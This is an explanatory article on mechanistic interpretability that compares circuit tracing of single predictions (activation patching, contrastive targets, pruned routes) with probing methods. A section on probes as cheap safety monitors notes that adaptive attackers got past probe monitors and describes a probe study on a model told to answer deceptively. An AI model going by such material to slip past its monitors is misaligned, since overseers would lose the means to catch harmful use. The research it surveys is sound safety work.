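# Circuit explanations of individual neural network predictions, compared with probing

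## What it takes to explain one prediction from inside a network

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next piece of text. Engineers choose its architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody writes down the steps by which those numbers turn a question into an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps. One of its products is the circuit explanation, which identifies the internal units that were active on an input, the connections that carried their influence to the output, and how much each contributed. A probe is an older and simpler tool. It is a small, separate classifier that detects a chosen property from the values the network computes internally, whether or not the network uses that property.

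Most current work with either tool concerns the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and their competitors.

### One prompt through a transformer

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an interpretability tool for non-experts, uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which its model continues with "Rome". The model first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

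A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position's stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, the neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original size. For the Colosseum prompt, it is plausible that MLPs add facts about the landmark at the last token of its name, and that later attention heads carry the relevant fact forward to "of", where the network predicts the next word.

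Since every component only adds, the bookkeeping is easy. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are what the attention heads and the MLP of each layer added. (The formula omits a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which for any one input acts roughly like a constant factor.) At the last position, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. The products are the logits, one score per possible next token, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities.

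So the logit for "Rome" is also a sum, with one term for each component that wrote to the stream at the final position. This sum covers only the last step. A late attention head may have a large term because it copied something that an early MLP wrote at "Colosseum", but the MLP's output at that position has no term in the sum. Crediting the MLP requires tracing the influence backwards from the head.

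### The computational graph

Researchers can explain a prediction using the network's computational graph, which represents the whole calculation as nodes joined by one-way edges that never form a loop. A node is one unit of the calculation, such as an input token, an attention head, an MLP, an output logit, or something finer. An edge connects a node to a later node that its output affects. A route is a chain of edges that carried influence from input to output on one particular prompt, for instance from "Colosseum" through an early MLP and a later attention head to the logit for "Rome". A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that a researcher hypothesizes is the mechanism behind an output or a behaviour.

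This graph is very dense because whatever one component adds to the residual stream is available to all the components after it. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A full list of these edges would describe the calculation accurately but be too long to help anyone understand it. An explanation is succinct if it has few enough parts for a person to follow, and effective if it lets that person predict how changing one of the parts would affect the output.

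### Words, steps and tasks

Some people who ask why a model gave an answer want to know which words in the prompt mattered. Saliency methods score each input token by how much it mattered. A common method, gradient × input, computes how fast the output score would change if the token's vector moved slightly, then takes the dot product of that gradient with the vector. This takes little compute and scales, but Barez and colleagues note that it leaves out how the network processes the highlighted words. Maps of attention weights have a similar gap. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out that attention shows where information may have travelled, but not always what the information was or whether the output depended on it.

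A circuit for a single prediction shows the steps between the input and the output. In a joint review of circuit research on the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, processes the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Units that correspond to Texas became active first, followed by units that promote the answer "Austin". The circuit also included shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. A saliency map could give "Dallas" the same heavy weight whether its influence passed through Texas or went directly to Austin, so it could not show whether Texas was involved.

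Other researchers want to know how a model does a whole kind of task. In a standard example, indirect object identification, the model is given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary". To find a circuit for the task, researchers collect many such sentences and average each edge's effect over them. Wu and Barez call the result a capability circuit, and they call a circuit for a single prompt a query circuit. Lindsey and colleagues compare a single-prompt graph to an execution trace, the log of one run of a program. The graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39 without directly showing how it adds numbers in general.

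A task circuit is based on edge scores averaged over many inputs. Wu and Barez observe that averaging dilutes edges that score high on only a few inputs, which helps when those scores are noise. But someone investigating one strange answer may be looking for such an edge, so reusing the task circuit for every prediction, though convenient, can miss it.

### Choosing the target

The question "Why did the model say Rome?" is still too vague to trace, because tracing works backwards from a single number, the target, which someone has to choose.

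*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows how much an explanation can depend on the choice of target, even when the model and prompt stay the same. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". If the target is the score for "barking" alone, saliency methods usually put the most weight on the word just before the predicted word, here "from", which calls for a verb in "-ing". If the target is the score for "barking" minus the score for "crying", the important word is "dog". If "walking" replaces "crying", the important word is "stop".

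Yin and Neubig also tried this on pairs of sentences in which a grammar rule determines which word should matter. Explanations that targeted a difference between scores matched the rule better overall, while those that targeted a single score did not always do better than random numbers. This is decent evidence for using contrastive targets in grammar, but weaker evidence for using them where nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

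The usual contrastive target is the logit difference. With $u$ for a token's fixed output vector and $h$ for the final residual stream, it is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) = h \cdot (u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}})$$

Anything that raises the logits for Rome and Paris equally cancels out of the difference between them, including whatever part of the network determined that the next word should be a city. The difference can therefore help explain why the model chose Rome over Paris, but not why it named a city at all.

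The alternatives have problems of their own:

- A raw logit has no natural zero, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) gives a case where this bites: GPT-2's raw logits sit around −100, and a method whose credits must add up to the target ends up explaining that arbitrary offset. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary avoids it.
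- Probabilities distort the size of effects. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but warn that it rises both when the right answer's logit rises and when the wrong answer's logit falls, so a change that merely damages the model can look like an improvement. They advise checking the two logits separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) goes further and attributes to each option's own logit to keep the competing options separate. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) adds the sensible precaution of fixing both tokens before changing anything in the network. Otherwise, the strongest rival token may change during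 the experiment, which would change the quantity being measured.

Long answers raise another difficulty, because the target belongs to one token and the mistake may be spread over hundreds. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied failures of small open models on standard benchmarks. They took the earliest token at which the output left a correct path and looked for an alternative token that would put the model back on it. They found a clean pair of tokens for 40.7% of failures on a mathematics benchmark and for only 17.0% on GAIA2, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents. Most of the failures they collected therefore had no well-defined target, although their criterion was strict and a looser one would admit more cases.

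### Changing an activation and choosing the contrast

Once there is a target, the basic experiment is to change something inside the network and measure how the target changes. Ablation removes the contribution of a node or an edge. The crudest version sets the activation to zero, and a milder one sets it to its average over a dataset. Both discard all the information the activation carried. In the Colosseum prompt, that might include the landmark, that the sentence is in English, and that it states a location.

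Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement value comes from a run on a different input. Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), describe three runs: one on the original prompt, one on an altered prompt, and one that repeats either of these with an activation copied in from the other. Lincroft and colleagues took the residual stream at "Tower" in layer 20 from a run on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and pasted it into the Colosseum run at the same layer, which changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". When they decoded the same vector directly into words, "France" came first and "Paris" only third, so reading the vector would have suggested a country, even though patching it changed the city.

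Showing that an activation affects a prediction takes an intervention, because a correlation can have other explanations. Suppose an activation is high on a thousand prompts about Italian landmarks and low on a thousand others. A probe would detect that pattern, but later layers may ignore the activation, or something earlier in the network may cause both the activation and the answer. To test for an effect, researchers hold the prompt and the weights constant, overwrite that one activation and run the rest of the network again. Any change in the output must then come from the edit. The result shows only how much difference the activation made to one target, on one prompt, compared with one replacement.

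The altered prompt is the contrast input, and it shapes the result as much as the target does. Heimersheim and Nanda go through three options for the Colosseum:

| Original prompt | Contrast input | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" | "The Louvre is in" | Parts that handle the landmark and recall where it is |
| "The Colosseum is in" | "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Parts that carry the language of the prompt |
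| "The Colosseum is in the city of" | "The Colosseum is in the country of" | Parts that select which fact about the landmark to recall |

The contrast input usually suggests the target too. The natural choice is "Rome" minus "Paris" for the Louvre input and "Rome" minus "Italy" for the country version.

Patching between two prompts misses the parts of the network that handle what the prompts share. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts that deal with the two people, but not the parts that establish that the answer is a country. Small differences between the prompts also matter. In the John and Mary sentence, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and so does swapping the two names throughout. The first edit also moves the right answer from the second name in the sentence to the first, so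 it can expose parts that track position, while the swap leaves the position unchanged. Wu and Barez build their contrast inputs by removing the cue that guides the model to its answer, which is a reasonable default for exam-style questions. Failures in ordinary use often have no obvious cue to remove, which Tan and colleagues identify as a weakness of patching methods.

The direction of the patch matters too. Patching from a contrast run into the original run shows which activations the answer needs, while patching the other way shows which ones are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that needs both words raises the logit for "Prize". If the contrast input is random words, pasting its activations into the "Nobel Peace" run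 breaks the answer at the head, the neuron and both input words, which reveals every part of the circuit. Pasting "Nobel Peace" activations into the random run restores the answer only at the neuron, because the neuron's output already includes the effect of everything upstream, whereas restoring the head still leaves "Peace" missing.

### Choosing the unit

The experimenter also has to decide how large a piece to change. It could be the whole residual stream at one position, the output of one head or MLP, or a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large pieces and moving to smaller ones. Large pieces keep the graph manageable, but if the MLP in layer 9 does many jobs, finding that it mattered explains little.

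Neurons are often hard to interpret, though they seem the natural unit of explanation and are readable in some networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and a circuit made of them is hard to read because a strong activation could mean any of several unrelated things.

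A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore store many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. The concepts would interfere a little, which is tolerable if only a few are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

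Researchers can use the idea without settling that dispute. They train a separate model to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where each $\phi_i$ is a direction and $\alpha_i$ is its strength on the input, zero for nearly all of them. These directions are the features, and many of them match a concept that a person can name. The Texas and Austin units in Gemma were features. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, builds its graphs from features by swapping the network's MLPs for more readable substitutes. The price is that the nodes then belong to a stand-in, which may not compute the answer the way the original does. Wu and Barez prefer to trace the heads and MLPs of the original network, and accept that those are harder to put a name to.

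## When to train a probe and when to trace a circuit

To trace a circuit, a researcher must first choose a target, a contrast input and a unit. Training a probe mostly takes labelled examples, which a person or another model can often supply quickly.

### Training a probe

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a probe to detect conversations in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Their procedure is typical:

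1. Label examples. They had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes messages and rate each from 1 to 10, then threw out the middling ones. They also threw out messages that giveaway words such as "trivial" would have sorted on their own.
2. Record activations. They ran every message through Llama-3.3-70B and saved the residual stream at layer 31 of 80, which they had picked by cross-validation.
3. Fit a classifier. The simplest version averages the saved vectors over all tokens to get $\bar h$, then learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$. The language model's own weights stay frozen.
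4. Test on held-out data. They used six datasets from other sources, including medical notes and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful replies.

The classifier in the third step is

$$p(\text{high-stakes}) = \sigma(w \cdot \bar h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a message falls.

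High accuracy in the last step shows that the two groups of messages produce different activations at layer 31, and that the difference is regular enough for a simple formula to detect in new text. But the probe may have computed the answer from pieces of information that the model never combined, and the model may not use the information at all. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but it wouldn't follow that the pond represents the word.

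### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to learn the task. They trained probes to predict parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

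| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because it makes words easier to identify.

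Later work found problems with the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random tag can make the control a fairly trivial lookup that doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that replacing the trained language model with one whose weights were random substantially lowered accuracy on the control task. If the control measured only the probe's capacity to memorise, the choice of model shouldn't have mattered. A control score therefore also depends on how easily the activations reveal the identity of each word.

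As an alternative, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly the labels can be transmitted given the activations, which counts a probe's complexity against it. Control tasks have stayed in use, however. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a check on probe accuracy, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the 2019 procedure almost exactly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which compares a probe for the direction of cause and effect with the model's yes-or-no answers, uses shuffled labels. It also keeps each question and its reversed version on the same side of the train-test split, so the probe can't score well because it was trained on the other half of a pair.

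These controls are cheap and worth running. However, a probe can pass all of them on information that the network ignores.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with three inputs, each 0 or 1, and three hidden units:

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_2, \qquad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3 - 1)$$

$$y = 2h_1 + 0h_2 + 3h_3$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so $h_3$ is 1 when $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. $h_2$ has a weight of zero in the output.

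Now train a probe to predict $x_2$ from the hidden units. The rule "answer 1 if $h_2$ is above 0.5" is right on all eight possible inputs. To find out what the output depends on, take two of those inputs and set each hidden unit to zero in turn:

| Input | Hidden units | $y$ | $y$ without $h_1$ | $y$ without $h_2$ | $y$ without $h_3$ | Probe for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
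| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

On (1, 1, 0) the whole output comes through one route, from $x_1$ through $h_1$ to $y$. On (1, 1, 1) that route still contributes 2, and a second route through $h_3$ adds 3. The explanation of the output has changed, while the probe gives the same correct answer about $x_2$ both times. Removing $h_2$ makes no difference to either output. (A circuit for the first input would leave out $h_3$, because it is inactive there, even though it is the unit that would raise the output if $x_3$ changed.)

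The second route starts at two inputs, so it is hard to divide credit between them. On (1, 1, 1), changing $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 5, and changing $x_3$ to 0 lowers it by 3. Those effects add up to 8, more than the output, because $h_3$ is active only when both inputs are 1 and each input gets full credit for it.

A probe for $x_3$ does worse than the one for $x_2$. When $x_1$ is 1, $h_3$ equals $x_3$, so the probe can always be right. When $x_1$ is 0, $h_3$ is 0 whatever $x_3$ is, so the probe can do no better than chance. Over the eight inputs, no probe of any kind can beat 75%. Ranking the variables by probe accuracy would put $x_2$, which never affects the output, above $x_3$, which can raise the output from 2 to 5.

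### Removing what the probe found

In a real network, information about a property usually lies along many directions, and there is rarely a weight of exactly zero to settle the matter. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting the information and measuring whether the model got worse at its main job. For a single probe direction $w$, the deletion is

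$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

After this, $w \cdot h' = 0$, so that probe can no longer detect the property. Another probe may still detect it along a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on what remained, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label.

The experiment included two controls. One removed the same number of random directions, since any damage to the activations might lower the model's performance. The other gave the damaged model the correct labels for the missing property and retrained its output step, to test whether the absence of that property explained the drop in performance.

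Elazar and colleagues deleted information from BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts words from their context, to see whether its predictions got worse. With the word itself visible, BERT predicted it correctly 94% of the time. Removing fine-grained parts of speech cut that to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%, which is evidence that the model used parts of speech. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but deleting that information left BERT's accuracy about the same. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so this result applies only to the last layer.

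Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removing a property. Six is a small sample, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021) describes models that encoded properties well above chance even when the researchers had distributed those properties in the training data as random noise.

But the original deletion method was very blunt, removing 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations for grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment and found that, for fine-grained parts of speech, random deletion reduced accuracy to 5%, lower than the 15% after targeted deletion. These results therefore don't show that BERT used parts of speech.

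They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, found by comparing that label's average activation with the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about a property. With mean projection, deleting parts of speech cut word prediction to 65%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 94%. With LEACE, the corresponding figures were 71% and 94%. The conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech holds up, but it relies on them much less than the original figure suggested.

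More recent work scores the edit itself. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) defines completeness as how fully an edit changes the intended property, and selectivity as how well it leaves other properties alone (a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's). Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies these scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reports perfect completeness for a new editing method. The scores come from additional probes, so they can miss anything those probes fail to detect.

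### How far "presence is not use" goes

A probe alone can show that a model contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Some probes, however, also have strong causal evidence behind them. A well-known case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that researchers trained to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello with legal moves, without any direct input about the board's state.

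*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that linear probes did poorly at telling whether a square on an Othello board was black, white or empty, while nonlinear probes did well. The model did have a linear representation of the board, but the linear probes missed it because of how the squares were labelled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes worked once the labels "black" and "white" were changed to "mine" and "yours", meaning the player about to move and the opponent. It also reports controlling the model's moves with simple vector arithmetic on this representation, which is much better evidence that the model uses the representation than probe accuracy alone.

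Simple arithmetic shows why the change of labels matters. Let $m$ be +1 for a piece that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A piece is black exactly when $mt$ is positive. Suppose a linear score $\alpha m + \beta t + b$ were positive for black pieces and negative for white ones. The scores of the two black cases, $(m, t) = (1, 1)$ and $(−1, −1)$, add up to $2b$, so $b$ would have to be positive. The scores of the two white cases also add up to $2b$, so $b$ would have to be negative. No such score exists, even for a model that stores both $m$ and $t$ perfectly. A failed linear probe therefore only shows that one property, labelled in one way, wasn't linearly available in the activations being probed.

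Interventions along a probe's direction can also give the wrong answer. In the earlier three-unit network, if every training example had $x_1 = x_2$, a probe for $x_2$ could put equal weight on $h_1$ and $h_2$ and never make a mistake in training. On the input (1, 1, 0), deleting the probe's direction from the hidden units sets both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero, and the output falls from 2 to 0. The drop comes entirely from setting $h_1$ to zero, but it could be mistaken for proof that the network uses $x_2$.

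In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar mixture in a real probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and took an existing probe that detects whether a statement is true. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features, and ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the difference between the "True" and "False" logits was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

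Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer for up to 27% of statements. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score much more than removing the shared ones did. However, 27% was the most favorable result, and the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the data and tested on the other half. The probe's direction apparently mixes features that the model relies on to different degrees, but a gap of that size in one layer of one model doesn't support a general claim about how much of a probe's direction a model doesn't use.

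Conversely, activations sometimes affect the output even though a probe can hardly decode them. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. The model splits each image into square patches and treats them like tokens. They took a shape that appeared in both a two-shape image and a one-shape image, and copied its middle-layer activation from the first image into the second. The model's count went from 1 to 2, even though linear probes did poorly at recovering the count from such patches. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying their activations no longer changed the answer.

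This was a toy task, and patching sometimes failed to restore the full count when the image had more shapes. But an activation that changes the count must carry some information about it. The weak probe results mean that a linear probe applied to one image patch at a time couldn't extract much of that information.

### Looking for the components that compute a variable

Removing information from a model can show that the model needs it without showing which parts of the network produce it. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) guess that the network computes a certain variable on the way to its answer, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and then look for the neurons that compute it.

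One method freezes the network's weights and learns a mask that keeps or drops each neuron within one attention block or MLP. Training rewards masks that make the block's output vectors similar when the variable being studied has the same value and different when it doesn't, and penalises every neuron the mask keeps. To test the mask, researchers take one sample output for each value of the variable and classify new inputs by the nearest sample. They also switch off the neurons they found and check whether the model fails as expected.

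One circuit probing experiment clearly shows how the method differs from ordinary probing. Researchers trained a small transformer to compute $a^2 + b$ modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing by 113), which requires $a^2$ but not $b^2$. Linear and nonlinear probes still predicted $b^2$ with 100% accuracy, because the activations contained $b$, which determines $b^2$. Circuit probing predicted $b^2$ with 54.9% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

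Amnesic probing was also misleading here. Deleting the information about $b^2$ also deleted $b$, so the model got worse and $b^2$ looked important, even though the sum needs only $b$. A control task would probably have revealed a problem, since a probe that can learn to map $b$ to $b^2$ could learn to map $b$ to random labels just as well.

Circuit probing also worked on a real language model, GPT-2 Small. Lepori and colleagues used sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the nearer noun could mislead the model about the verb. The model became much worse at choosing between "is" and "are" when they switched off the neurons they had found with circuit probing in the attention block of layer 6, but not when they switched off the same number of random neurons from the rest of the block.

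The circuit probing paper reports no circuit for subject-verb agreement in the larger GPT-2 Medium, but cautions that the method can't yet show that a real model does *not* compute something. Nor does a drop in performance after switching off neurons prove that they compute the variable. In the arithmetic model, switching off the neurons that the search returned for $b^2$ destroyed performance, even though those neurons didn't compute $b^2$. Circuit probing also works on one block at a time and, like an ordinary probe, needs labels for the variable. It can find where the network computes whether the subject is plural, but not how that information reaches the word "are".

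### Probes as cheap monitors

If the aim is to catch dangerous requests, it matters much less whether the model uses the information that a probe picks up. The probe only has to be right often enough, and it costs very little because the model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives an estimate for Gemma 3 27B. A linear probe that covers all 46 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each, takes

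$$2 \times 46 \times 4096 \approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, running the model itself takes about 54 billion.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since put such probes into public versions of Gemini. The paper's best probes made about as few errors as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When a probe handled the clear cases and Flash handled the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars were wide. A cheaper setting still beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

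Probes used for monitoring can fail on inputs unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Averaging over tokens can cause this, since ten suspicious tokens in a prompt of ten thousand barely move the average. The team got better results by using the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text instead. But none of their techniques did much to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts to get past the monitor.

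The high-stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues has similar strengths and limits. It used about a millionth of the compute of the language models they compared it with, and roughly matched the medium-sized ones overall. At a threshold where 1% of harmless conversations triggered a false alarm, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%. Both rates are too low for a system that blocks users automatically, but a probe can still be a useful first filter. Activation probes did better in preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), where they outperformed much larger language models at spotting harmful prompts.

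Monitors that need little computation also let an operator watch for many things at once. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) builds monitors from simple logical rules that use about four features each. A model running alongside 1,000 of them kept 97–98% of its normal speed. The monitors averaged 80.5% accuracy over 24 tasks, about one percentage point below probes that could use 16,000 features. A person can read the whole rule and see why the monitor raised an alarm, though the rule doesn't explain how the model produced its answer.

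Tracing a circuit by patching takes far more compute than probing, because each patched part needs a separate run (here and in the table below, one pass of an input through the model). Testing each edge of GPT-2 Small separately would take more than 32,000 runs for a single prediction, although faster approximations exist. That much compute rules out tracing every conversation, but it may be worthwhile for a few that a probe has flagged.

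| Question | Tool | Labels needed | Cost per input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this input have the property? | Probe as a monitor | Yes, ideally from data like the inputs it will meet | Almost nothing beyond the normal run | A score | Failing on unfamiliar inputs |
| Does this layer contain the information? | Probe with a control task | Yes, plus random labels | Almost nothing beyond the normal run | Accuracy and selectivity | Crediting the model with the probe's work, or taking a failed linear probe as proof of absence |
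| Does the output depend on the information? | Probe with removal or steering | Yes | About one extra run | The change in the output | Disturbing correlated information |
| Which components compute the variable? | Circuit probing | Yes, for a variable that someone has guessed | About one extra run, after training a mask for each block | A set of neurons within one block | Taking damage as proof, or a failed search as absence |
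| Why did the model give this output here? | Single-prediction circuit | No property labels, but a target and usually a contrast input | Two runs plus one per patched part, or fewer with approximations | Routes and their contributions | Applying the result to other inputs or targets |

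## Tracing the routes inside the original network

Researchers traced the route behind a single prediction in image classifiers before they tried it in language models. They first used pruning, in which they switched off as many units as possible without changing the answer and treated the remaining units as the route.

### From pruning to contribution

In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, pruned VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its layers consist of channels, each of which maps where in the image one learned pattern appears. For each photograph, they multiplied every channel by an adjustable gate $\lambda$, started all the gates at 1, and spent 30 steps of gradient descent minimising

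$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x;\Lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's normal prediction for the image $x$, and $f(x;\Lambda)$ is its prediction with the gates in place. The first term penalises any change in the prediction, and the second pushes the gates towards zero. The channels whose gates stay above zero form the route. Because the gates only have to preserve the network's own prediction, the method also works when that prediction is wrong.

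The average route kept 13.5% of the channels, compared with 89% when Wang and colleagues pruned the weakest activations first. Switching off the most important 1% of each route, or 0.13% of all channels, lowered accuracy by about 34%. They also traced routes for adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the network. In the later layers, these routes stopped resembling those for the original photographs and came to resemble those for the wrong category. Wang and colleagues described their routes as "succinct and effective" compared with methods that probe a network's intermediate responses.

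But a small set of units that reproduces the answer may not be the set that produced it. Take a network with two units and one output:

$$a = 1, \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a), \qquad y = a + b$$

In the normal run, $b$ is 0 and the whole output of 1 comes from $a$. If pruning removes $a$, $b$ switches on and the output is still 1. Pruning could therefore return $b$ as the route, even though $b$ contributed nothing to the output being explained.

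*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) found that this happens in VGG-16. The paper includes a pruning algorithm designed to fail in this way, and about 69% of the neurons in its routes had been inactive on the original image. For the 2018 method the figure was about 8%, or higher when the gates started at random values.

They proposed ranking neurons by contribution instead. For a neuron with activation $a_j$ and a network output $\Phi$, the simplest version is

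$$c_j = \left| a_j \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a_j} \right|$$

which approximates how much the output would change if the neuron went to zero. An inactive neuron always scores zero, so it can't enter the route ahead of one that contributed. Khakzar and colleagues then generated images that maximised the output of a route. For a photograph of figs, the routes chosen by contribution produced an image of the figs alone, while most of the pruned routes produced nothing recognisably related to the photograph.

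A more recent method for images simplifies the photograph before tracing anything. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, train a small network from scratch for each image to mask out as many pixels as possible while preserving the classifier's label and internal activations. They run the masked image through the classifier, keep the most active channels in each layer, and score the edge from channel $s$ to channel $d$ as

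$$w_{s \to d} = \lVert W_{d,s} \rVert_1 \cdot E_s$$

where $W_{d,s}$ holds the weights between the two channels and $E_s$ measures how active $s$ was. A second set of edge scores uses gradients.

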